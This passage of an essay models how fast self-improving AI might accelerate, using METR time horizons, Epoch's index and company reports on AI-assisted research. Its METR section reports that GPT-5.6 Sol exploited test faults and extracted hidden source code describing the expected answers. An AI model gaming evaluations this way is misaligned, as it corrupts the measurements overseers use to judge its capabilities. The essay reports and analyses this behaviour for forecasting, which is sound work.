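Several readers doubted that an AI would stay close to the research community's level of intelligence for long. One argued that a single brilliant person can see in seconds what a thousand dull people would miss in hours, so an AI that became slightly more intelligent than the community could soon be far ahead of it. The author replied that people differ in biology, which doesn't show that brilliant people have a better algorithm for an AI to adopt.

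Another reader objected that the world's researchers don't act as one mind with one goal, and that an AI would be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The author admitted that a single number for research ability was a rough approximation but saw no alternative. An AI with uneven skills would match people at different times on different tasks, so progress may speed up well before it can do everything.

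The essay's equation counts only the AI's work. If human researchers also continued at their old rate, progress at parity would be twice as fast. Using the essay's numbers, the first doubling would then take 32 years instead of 55.

A reader further objected that an AI, unlike people, can redesign its own mind, so its percentage growth would rise. This reader imagined growth of 1.25% in the first year, 2.5% in the second and 6% in the third, with the AI doubling its intelligence in about five years. Someone else asked why growth wouldn't stay at 1.25% of an ever larger number, which is what exponential growth already means. The first reader conceded the point, but added that early improvements might make later ones easier. The essay's author agreed that they might, but noted that improvements can also run out, and thought it unclear which effect would be stronger.

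The essay includes a second model in which the percentage does rise. It treats the AI's thinking ability and its knowledge about how to think as two quantities, each of which grows in proportion to both. The author tried various settings and got a sudden, extremely sharp takeoff, but still preferred the simple exponential, partly because it was the obvious choice.

If the two quantities start equal and initially grow at 1.25% a year, the AI doubles in 40 years, doubles again in the next 20, and becomes infinite in the model 80 years from the start. If they start at the rate that triples efficiency in a year, the first doubling takes five and a half months and the AI becomes infinite after 11 months. The sharper-than-exponential curve shortens the first doubling by only 28%, whereas changing the measure of progress shortened it almost ninetyfold. For anyone planning a response at parity, the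 growth constant at that moment therefore matters much more than the shape of the curve.

Yudkowsky had used a parity argument himself in 1996 and reached the opposite conclusion. Chalmers quotes his version, in which computing speed doubles for every two years that designers work on it. AIs of human ability would also need two years for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would end the doublings at some finite point, and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate.

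In both arguments, the AI begins at the human rate. In the essay, each human research-year adds a fixed amount, while in the 1996 version, every two years of work double the speed. The parity argument doesn't establish which assumption is right.

### Additional hardware

The 58-year estimate also assumes that the AI's hardware never changes. In the essay's model, twice as much hardware doubles the growth constant and cuts the doubling time to 28 years, and four times as much cuts it to 14. The author recognized this danger and described a loop in which an AI with four times the hardware becomes four times as intelligent, earns four times as much money and buys more hardware.

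The author proposed boxing the AI, which means confining it so that it can't reach other computers. With several independent safeguards, only one has to work. But boxing only prevents an AI from taking hardware, and its owners may choose to give it more. The essay mentions that an AI could bring in money by impressing investors.

Suppose the growth constant starts at the essay's 1.25% and the owners double the hardware every 18 months from parity onwards. Software quality then doubles after about seven years, and again about 18 months later. Overall intelligence in this model is software quality times hardware, so it doubles at least every 18 months from the start. One reader expected a fast takeoff within a few years for this reason.

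Another reader objected that doubling a computer's hardware doesn't make it twice as intelligent. One example was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. In the worst case, twice the computing power lets the computer handle 1,001 cities instead of 1,000. The author replied that the computer would still solve the original problem twice as fast. The reader agreed, but said that a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster would not have superhuman intelligence.

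Both are right, and the effect on k depends on how the difficulty of upgrades changes. If the next upgrade is about as difficult as the last, doubling the hardware doubles k. If each upgrade is like adding another city, every doubling of hardware allows only one more upgrade, so exponential growth in hardware produces linear improvement.

*the curve of capability*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the rule that each doubling tends to bring the same increase in capability. *The Singularity is not coming* proposes a model in which a self-improving AI stagnates unless its computing resources grow exponentially, and may make only linear progress even if they do. But the travelling salesman example exaggerates the difficulty because it requires a perfect answer in the worst case. As one reply hinted, a good approximation takes much less work.

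Speed could be dangerous even if it didn't make an AI any more intelligent. A participant in *the curve of capability* imagined a person with an IQ of 150 running a million times faster, who would do a year's thinking every half minute. For practical purposes, this might as well be foom. One commenter on the 2013 essay thought an AI running at 100 times human speed would be about as powerful as a team of 100 people. Another thought it would do better, because on most problems one person with 100 days outperforms 100 people with one day each. A third pointed out that thinking faster doesn't help while researchers wait for an experiment to finish.

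### Limits on software improvement

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. One reader pointed out that for any task and machine, some program is the most efficient possible, so a program that is already 25% as efficient as that one can double its efficiency only twice. A program at 0.1% could double it about ten times.

This limits how far an AI could improve but is little evidence of how fast it would get there. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, take about 550 years at the essay's growth constant and just over six years if each doubling takes 7.6 months. A limit is reassuring only if it is low, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency would be enormous.

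The essay cites research on compilers as evidence that software improves slowly. From about 1970 to 2001, better compilers made typical integer programs 3.3 times faster and typical floating-point programs, which calculate with decimals, 8.1 times faster. These gains imply doubling times of about 18 and 10 years. Using these doubling times in the parity argument would make the AI double its intelligence three to five times as fast.

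Compiler gains probably understate progress, too. A reader objected that compilers translate the same program, whereas researchers also find better ways to solve the underlying problem. For simulations of electrically conducting fluids, the reader cited a speedup of about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. An AI could also change both its methods and its compiler. The reader expected the first AI of this kind to have much room for improvement, because it would probably rely on many new algorithms that no one had perfected.

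Improvements could also become harder to find before they ran out. *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argues that self-improvement is "not like compound interest", because one good idea doesn't guarantee another and the easy ideas come first. In the essay's terms, r would fall as u rose. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but expects a 10% gain in ability to lead to a larger gain in the next generation. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer.

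Yudkowsky also doubted that returns diminish. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and he concluded from this that evolution met no diminishing returns on its way to human intelligence. *Why AI may not foom* counters that evolution could improve the number of neurons, their connections and their energy supply along with the mental software, while a boxed AI could improve only its software. This objection weakens the evidence from evolution, but it doesn't show that software improvements are rare.

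### How much of the argument survives

One reader rejected the whole approach. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky's original point was that there is no prior reason to expect a self-improving AI to improve slowly enough for humans to react, and that schematic equations don't provide one. The author replied that equations are fine as long as people put no more weight on them than on words.

Yudkowsky's point is correct, but there is no prior reason to expect a rate too fast for humans either. The parity argument is better than either presumption because it connects the AI's initial speed to something people can measure. An AI that does as much research as all human researchers would about double the rate of progress if they kept working, and maintain it if they stopped. To turn decades of progress into days, the AI would have to go far beyond parity, for instance because its developers had enough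 spare computers to run a hundred times as many copies.

This initial speed does not have to be slow. To predict the growth constant at parity, we need to know how much human researchers are improving AI's research ability in the last years before parity. If a year of their work raises that ability by 1%, governments have generations to prepare, but if it triples that ability, they have to respond within 11 months, and their best chance to prepare is before parity.

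## How fast AI capabilities have grown, 2019 to 2026

The 2013 essay derived its growth constant from two dates because it had no measurement of how fast AI was improving. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published one in March 2025. The length of the tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, slightly faster than the population of Austin's rabbits had.

### How METR measures a time horizon

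*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes.

METR first pays people to attempt the tasks, most of which involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. We can write the curve as

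p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t, H is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and models usually finish much sooner.

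The people METR times are also new to the task. Someone who already knows the code may need far less time, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates of up to a tenfold difference. This affects the horizon more than the growth constant. If an experienced employee could do every task in a tenth of METR's time, every horizon would be ten times shorter, but horizons would double just as often.

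Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample is very small and biased. The reasoning above partly answers this objection, because a bias that is the same for all tasks leaves k unchanged. A bias that grows with task length would change k, and there is some reason to worry about one. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 collection, and used estimates for the rest. These tasks have the most influence on the horizons of the newest models.

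### Doubling times since 2019

In that January update, METR (2026) increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and calculated the trend again. The result depends heavily on where the fit begins:

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | k per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | old or new | 196 days | 1.29 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 days | 1.53 | 4.6-fold |
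| Since 2023 | new | 131 days | 1.93 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 days | 2.32 | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | new | 89 days | 2.84 | 17-fold |

Under the delay rule kτ < 1, a response can lag by nine months at the growth rate in the first row and by four months at the rate in the last. Doubling times near four months, which correspond to a k of about 2.1, have since become the usual figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this figure for METR's chart as a whole.

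METR's 95% interval for the doubling time in its new fit since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the fit since 2024, which shows the fastest growth and is based on the fewest models.

The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the measured doubling time. On the old tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and its GPT-5 (August 2025) had a horizon of 138 minutes. On the new tasks, the same two models have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, so the doubling time between them falls from 188 days to 148. METR considers the new tasks better, but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

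The January values were also a little too high for recent models. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. This is enough to slow the most recent trend slightly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI has risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

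We can't turn these points directly into a growth constant. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 162. The 2.5% increase is meaningless because the index, like the 2013 essay's count of research-years, has no natural zero.

According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. The horizon is therefore proportional to 2^(ECI/5), and a gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year. The doubling time is 130 days and k is 1.94, almost exactly METR's result since 2023. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the conversion comes from METR's own measurements. At OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, the doubling time is 111 days.

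The same progress is a straight line on Epoch's scale and an exponential on METR's, just as a steady rise in a chess player's rating means exponential growth in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The claim that "AI is improving exponentially" can therefore reflect the choice of scale rather than a fact about AI.

The growth constant is still useful if it describes a quantity whose consequences people care about. Task length is a reasonable choice for someone deciding how much work to delegate. For recursive self-improvement, the better quantity is the speed at which AI does AI research, which neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index measures.

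A single index also hides differences between skills. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The six points between Astra's two scores equal about five months of progress at Epoch's rate.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Software efficiency, unlike Epoch's index, has a natural zero. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, so the same amount of computing went almost three times as far each year. This is close to the threefold gain used to illustrate the parity argument, and it gives a k of 1.04 per year. Their 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year.

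Later work raises doubts about whether this is a single constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions in small models and could explain only a small part of the gains. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs increases with the amount of computing. Efficiency therefore rose quickly partly because developers were buying more computers. The constant would have been lower with fixed hardware, as in the case of the boxed AI in the 2013 essay.

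### How a time horizon could become infinite

A time horizon also has a natural zero, but it behaves oddly at the high end of the scale. Suppose a model completes 60% of one-hour tasks, and its success rate falls five percentage points each time task length doubles. The rate reaches 50% after two doublings, so the model's horizon is four hours.

A later model that also completes 60% of one-hour tasks, but loses only one percentage point each time task length doubles, would have a horizon of 1,024 hours, about half a working year. A third model that loses nothing would have an infinite horizon, even though it fails 40% of one-hour tasks.

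Long tasks are difficult partly because they offer more chances to make a fatal mistake, so something like this could happen if a model reliably detected and corrected its mistakes. It would then no longer do worse as tasks got longer. Ordinary software already behaves this way in narrow fields. A program that multiplies numbers is just as reliable when the numbers are so long that a person would need a month, but no one would call it superintelligent.

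Time horizons could therefore grow hyperbolically, with each doubling quicker than the last, and reach infinity at a finite date without any runaway growth in intelligence. If the doubling time of METR's horizon keeps shrinking, that alone will not prove that AI is improving itself.

### Limits of the tests

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if the model fails some of the test tasks, and by February 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models to fail. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

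The next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, reached "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Such wide intervals make it hard to tell one growth constant from another. Horizons that double every 131 days grow 6.9-fold in a year, and horizons that double every 89 days grow 17-fold. These two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5 after a year, while the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. The forecasts would take almost three years to differ by a factor of 13. A fit to many models is more precise than a single reading, but a mistake in the longest tasks distorts all the recent readings.

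Cheating caused even greater uncertainty in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and each implies a different growth constant if we start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours seven months earlier:

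| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time | Implied k per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 197 days | 1.3 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 57 days | 4.4 |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given | under 38 days | over 6.7 |

METR considers none of the three horizons robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so the last row is hard to believe. The first row, which would mean that growth had returned to its average rate since 2019, rests on the same unreliable measurement.

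Models reach the top of tests with percentage scores even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in March 2026, when the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. It also reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had launched in July 2025, and described that test as saturated. The ARC-AGI-3 result depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the foundation uses for comparisons, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

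A percentage can't pass 100, so these scores have to follow something like the logistic curve in the rabbit example, with a ceiling set by the test. Converting them to odds removes the ceiling, but the resulting doubling times still aren't sensible estimates of how fast AI as a whole improves. The odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 doubled about every 19 days if we use the score of 62.7%, and about every nine days if we use 99.9%. Both are much faster than any doubling time for task length.

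### Growth on real work

Most of these tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies also train their models on such tasks, so progress on them could be faster than progress elsewhere. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration in WeirdML V2, a test that gives the model no external tools, but it had too little early data to rule it out.

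*Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's own research work. The success rate of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These four numbers are enough for a rough calculation with METR's curve. If we place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling time of five months, or a k of 1.7 per year. But the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate it would take more than a year and a half to double. The curve became flatter as b fell from 1.0 to 0.66, which means the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

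The 80% result is fragile because it extends the curve far below two hours, where the data begin. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warned that researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

Naam likewise estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at nine minutes. He calculates that Epoch's index, converted into task length, predicts a horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI's. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of growth at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening; if it stayed the same, forecasters could allow for a fixed delay. METR sees similar trends at 50% and 80% success on its own tasks, but if OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing this slowly, METR's growth constant doesn't apply to work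 that people need AI to do reliably.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, which is a further reason for caution.

METR has tried to cover more of this kind of work. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

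### One growth constant or a rising one

A single growth constant does not fit all of 2019 to 2026 well. METR's doubling time is shorter when the fit starts later. This is true for both the old tasks and the new ones, so the change of tasks can't be the only cause. Epoch's three measures also show acceleration.

The simplest explanation is that the growth constant k rose once, around 2024, and then stayed at about 2 per year. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", in December 2024. Such models work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them by rewarding correct answers, a method that works best in programming and mathematics. A new training method could raise k once without making it keep rising. Epoch has measured a steady rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, which fits this explanation.

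Alternatively, k may keep rising. METR's original paper compared an exponential with a hyperbola and found that the exponential fitted much better, but the comparison ended in March 2025 and so missed most of the fast growth.

The best evidence for a further rise comes from Anthropic, whose version of Epoch's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this figure (interval 1.5 to 2.8) from a METR investigation, which attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic had previously gained 14 points a year on Epoch's scale, it would now be gaining about 27, enough to double the 80% horizon every ten weeks.

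But the figure depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with competitors, which would raise the company's growth constant but not the industry's.

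OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% higher than Epoch's figure of 14, and the two figures use different versions of the index and different starting dates. The difference is much smaller than Anthropic's near doubling, so the rise is not yet visible across the leading companies.

The public data therefore support an exponential in task length that became steeper around 2024, at least for programming and mathematics, but they don't establish that it is still getting steeper. Anthropic may have seen the start of a second rise, but outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

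## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

If AI has begun to raise its own growth constant, AI companies should now be making progress faster than they did without it. They do write code faster, but coding is only part of AI research, and a company that speeds up one part still has to wait for the others.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them, or 40%, writing code. An AI model makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes 1.6 hours. The other 24 hours take as long as before, and the researcher finishes the week's work in 25.6 hours. Research is therefore about 1.6 times as fast (40 / 25.6). Even if coding took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

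This is Amdahl's law, named after a computer architect. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

*Why AI may not foom* used the same argument in 2013. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a case of it. The company's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. If the researcher in the example had to spend four more hours a week on review, the speed-up would fall from 1.6 to 1.35.

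The law can also understate the benefit, because more projects become worthwhile when coding takes less effort. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work, so without Claude probably no one would have done it.

To see what this does to the growth of AI, take a doubling time of four months, or a k of 2.1 per year. If all progress came from research, making research 1.6 times as fast would shorten the doubling time to 2.6 months. But AI also improves because companies train it on more computers. If half of the growth comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its old pace, the doubling time falls only to 3.1 months. The last column applies the delay rule kτ < 1 to this second case:

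| Speed of research | Doubling time if all progress comes from research | Doubling time if half does | Longest response delay if half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 5.8 months |
| 1.6 times | 2.6 months | 3.1 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 times | 2.0 months | 2.7 months | 3.8 months |
| 4 times | 1.0 month | 1.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 10 times | 0.4 months | 0.7 months | 1.0 month |

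Computing power also limits AI research, because researchers test ideas by training models. Someone who codes ten times faster can't run ten times as many experiments on the same computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

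### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer in 2024 would not have had time to write most of this code, and much of it may be worth less than the code people used to write by hand. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in a post that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Anthropic also thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain.

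Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the average results. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and later models reached 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

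These results doubled every 2.6 months on average, faster than METR's time horizons. The pace did not increase, since the doubling time was 2.4 months up to November and 3.0 months afterwards. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the result is not a real-world training speed-up. A company's own training code has less room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no one can make a program more than twice as fast if it already uses half of what the hardware can do.

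In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It "collaborated" (AL3) or led on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

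IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

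The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates the change. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The index also doesn't measure how much time Claude saves, so the published figures are compatible with very different speedups. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now take none, research is 1.35 times as fast. If collaboration also halves the time spent on another 64%, research is 2.4 times as fast.

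OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI's agents complete about a third of tasks that take people four to eight hours, and someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of those successes, so fewer than one in five tasks succeed without help.

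OpenAI's researchers nevertheless rely heavily on the agents. By mid-August, they were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had more computers by then. The agents still did very little high-level planning.

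AI has sped up planning and judgement less than other parts of research, so under Amdahl's law they increasingly limit how fast research can go. Anthropic tested judgement on 129 moments chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point, asked for the next step, and had another Claude model compare the answer with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

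### From code to results

Measured gains are smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. That is half of the eightfold increase in code, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People can also misjudge the direction of the effect. In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, although the models were much weaker then.

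Companies have nevertheless based safety decisions on such surveys. In early 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests.

The models' rate of improvement is better evidence. METR's autumn investigation found that this rate had roughly doubled at Anthropic, and six weeks earlier the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*.

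If growth doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI multiplied Anthropic's growth constant by 1.8. That would shorten a four-month doubling time to 2.2 months, and it would mean that eight times as much code produced less than twice the growth. If half of Anthropic's progress comes from research, as in the table above, research would have to be 2.6 times as fast. That is compatible with a true productivity gain somewhat below the fourfold gain staff reported.

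Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, objected that Anthropic's June figures only showed "faster coding — entirely under human control". That is a fair description of most of the figures, but AI can raise k while people stay in control. For example, a researcher who directs ten agents is still in charge and may get results sooner.

### The links in the feedback loop

A one-time speedup in research doesn't necessarily keep the growth constant k higher. It may bring the easy discoveries forward, and research may then slow again as the remaining ones get harder. To find out whether the increase lasts, we need to know how much each improvement helps produce the next.

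Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, break this feedback into three links:

- More efficient software makes AI more capable. They estimate that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, the ECI.
- More capable AI adds to research effort, which combines the work of people, AI agents and the computers that run experiments.
- More research effort makes the software more efficient. In recent years, both effort and efficiency have roughly tripled annually.

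The third link includes the growing difficulty of research. If companies have to triple their effort every year to keep software efficiency tripling, software that is twice as efficient takes twice the effort to improve at the same rate. Suppose AI makes research 1.6 times as fast, and this speedup is permanent but never grows. The software eventually becomes 1.6 times as efficient as it would have been without AI, a gain of about five months of progress, and k returns to its old value. k stays higher only if AI's speedup keeps growing.

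The loop sustains itself if a doubling of efficiency makes AI capable enough to double the research effort. The 4.5 points gained have to bring that doubling, which works out at about 15% more research effort per point. The paper expresses this as a product of the three links, which we can call the loop strength L:

L = 1 × 6.5 × (extra research effort per ECI point)

The 1 is the return to research, which is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e. If companies stopped hiring and buying computers, progress would keep accelerating if L is above 1 and gradually slow if L is below 1. AI's own contribution to research produces exponential growth only if L is exactly 1, so the simple exponential in the 2013 essay is the boundary case between acceleration and slowdown.

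The least certain part of the loop is how much research effort a more capable model adds. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on this, but they make a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff now report a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over those 16 points, that gain compounds at 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). L is then about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

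The 9% could be too high. It relies on what staff say about their own productivity, and it treats that productivity as all of research effort. By one estimate the paper cites, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour is a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity multiplies the total by only 1.6. That works out to 3% per point and an L of 0.2.

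The average over 16 points could also be too low for the newest models, because it hides any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the link to be strengthening. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

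The threshold is uncertain too. The authors assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth that counts all kinds of software improvement. At that rate, if research effort still only triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the loop would already sustain itself. Another estimate they cite, 2.5-fold growth, puts the threshold at 18%. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the authors, call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

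An acceleration could also stop after it starts. Some new algorithms work well only in large training runs, so an AI that designs better ones may have to wait for the computers to use them. The paper gives an extreme version in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the training compute, and capability is

min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until someone buys more computers. The loop might also speed up only the skills that AI research needs. Code optimisations are easy to check automatically, so AI could become much better at making them while its judgement or its usefulness in other jobs improves slowly.

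*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases. The number is above 1 when the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1. It can also be above 1 for the industry when it is below 1 for every company, because companies benefit from one another's improvements.

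### Growth below the threshold

A formula like the one for stray neutrons in Fermi's pile, 1 / (1 − m), follows from the equations of Cunningham and colleagues. If staff and computing power grow steadily and L stays constant below 1, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate of capabilities by

1 / (1 − L)

An L of 0.5 would double k, but the growth would never become self-sustaining. It would still depend on companies hiring people and buying computers, and people would have half as much time to respond to it.

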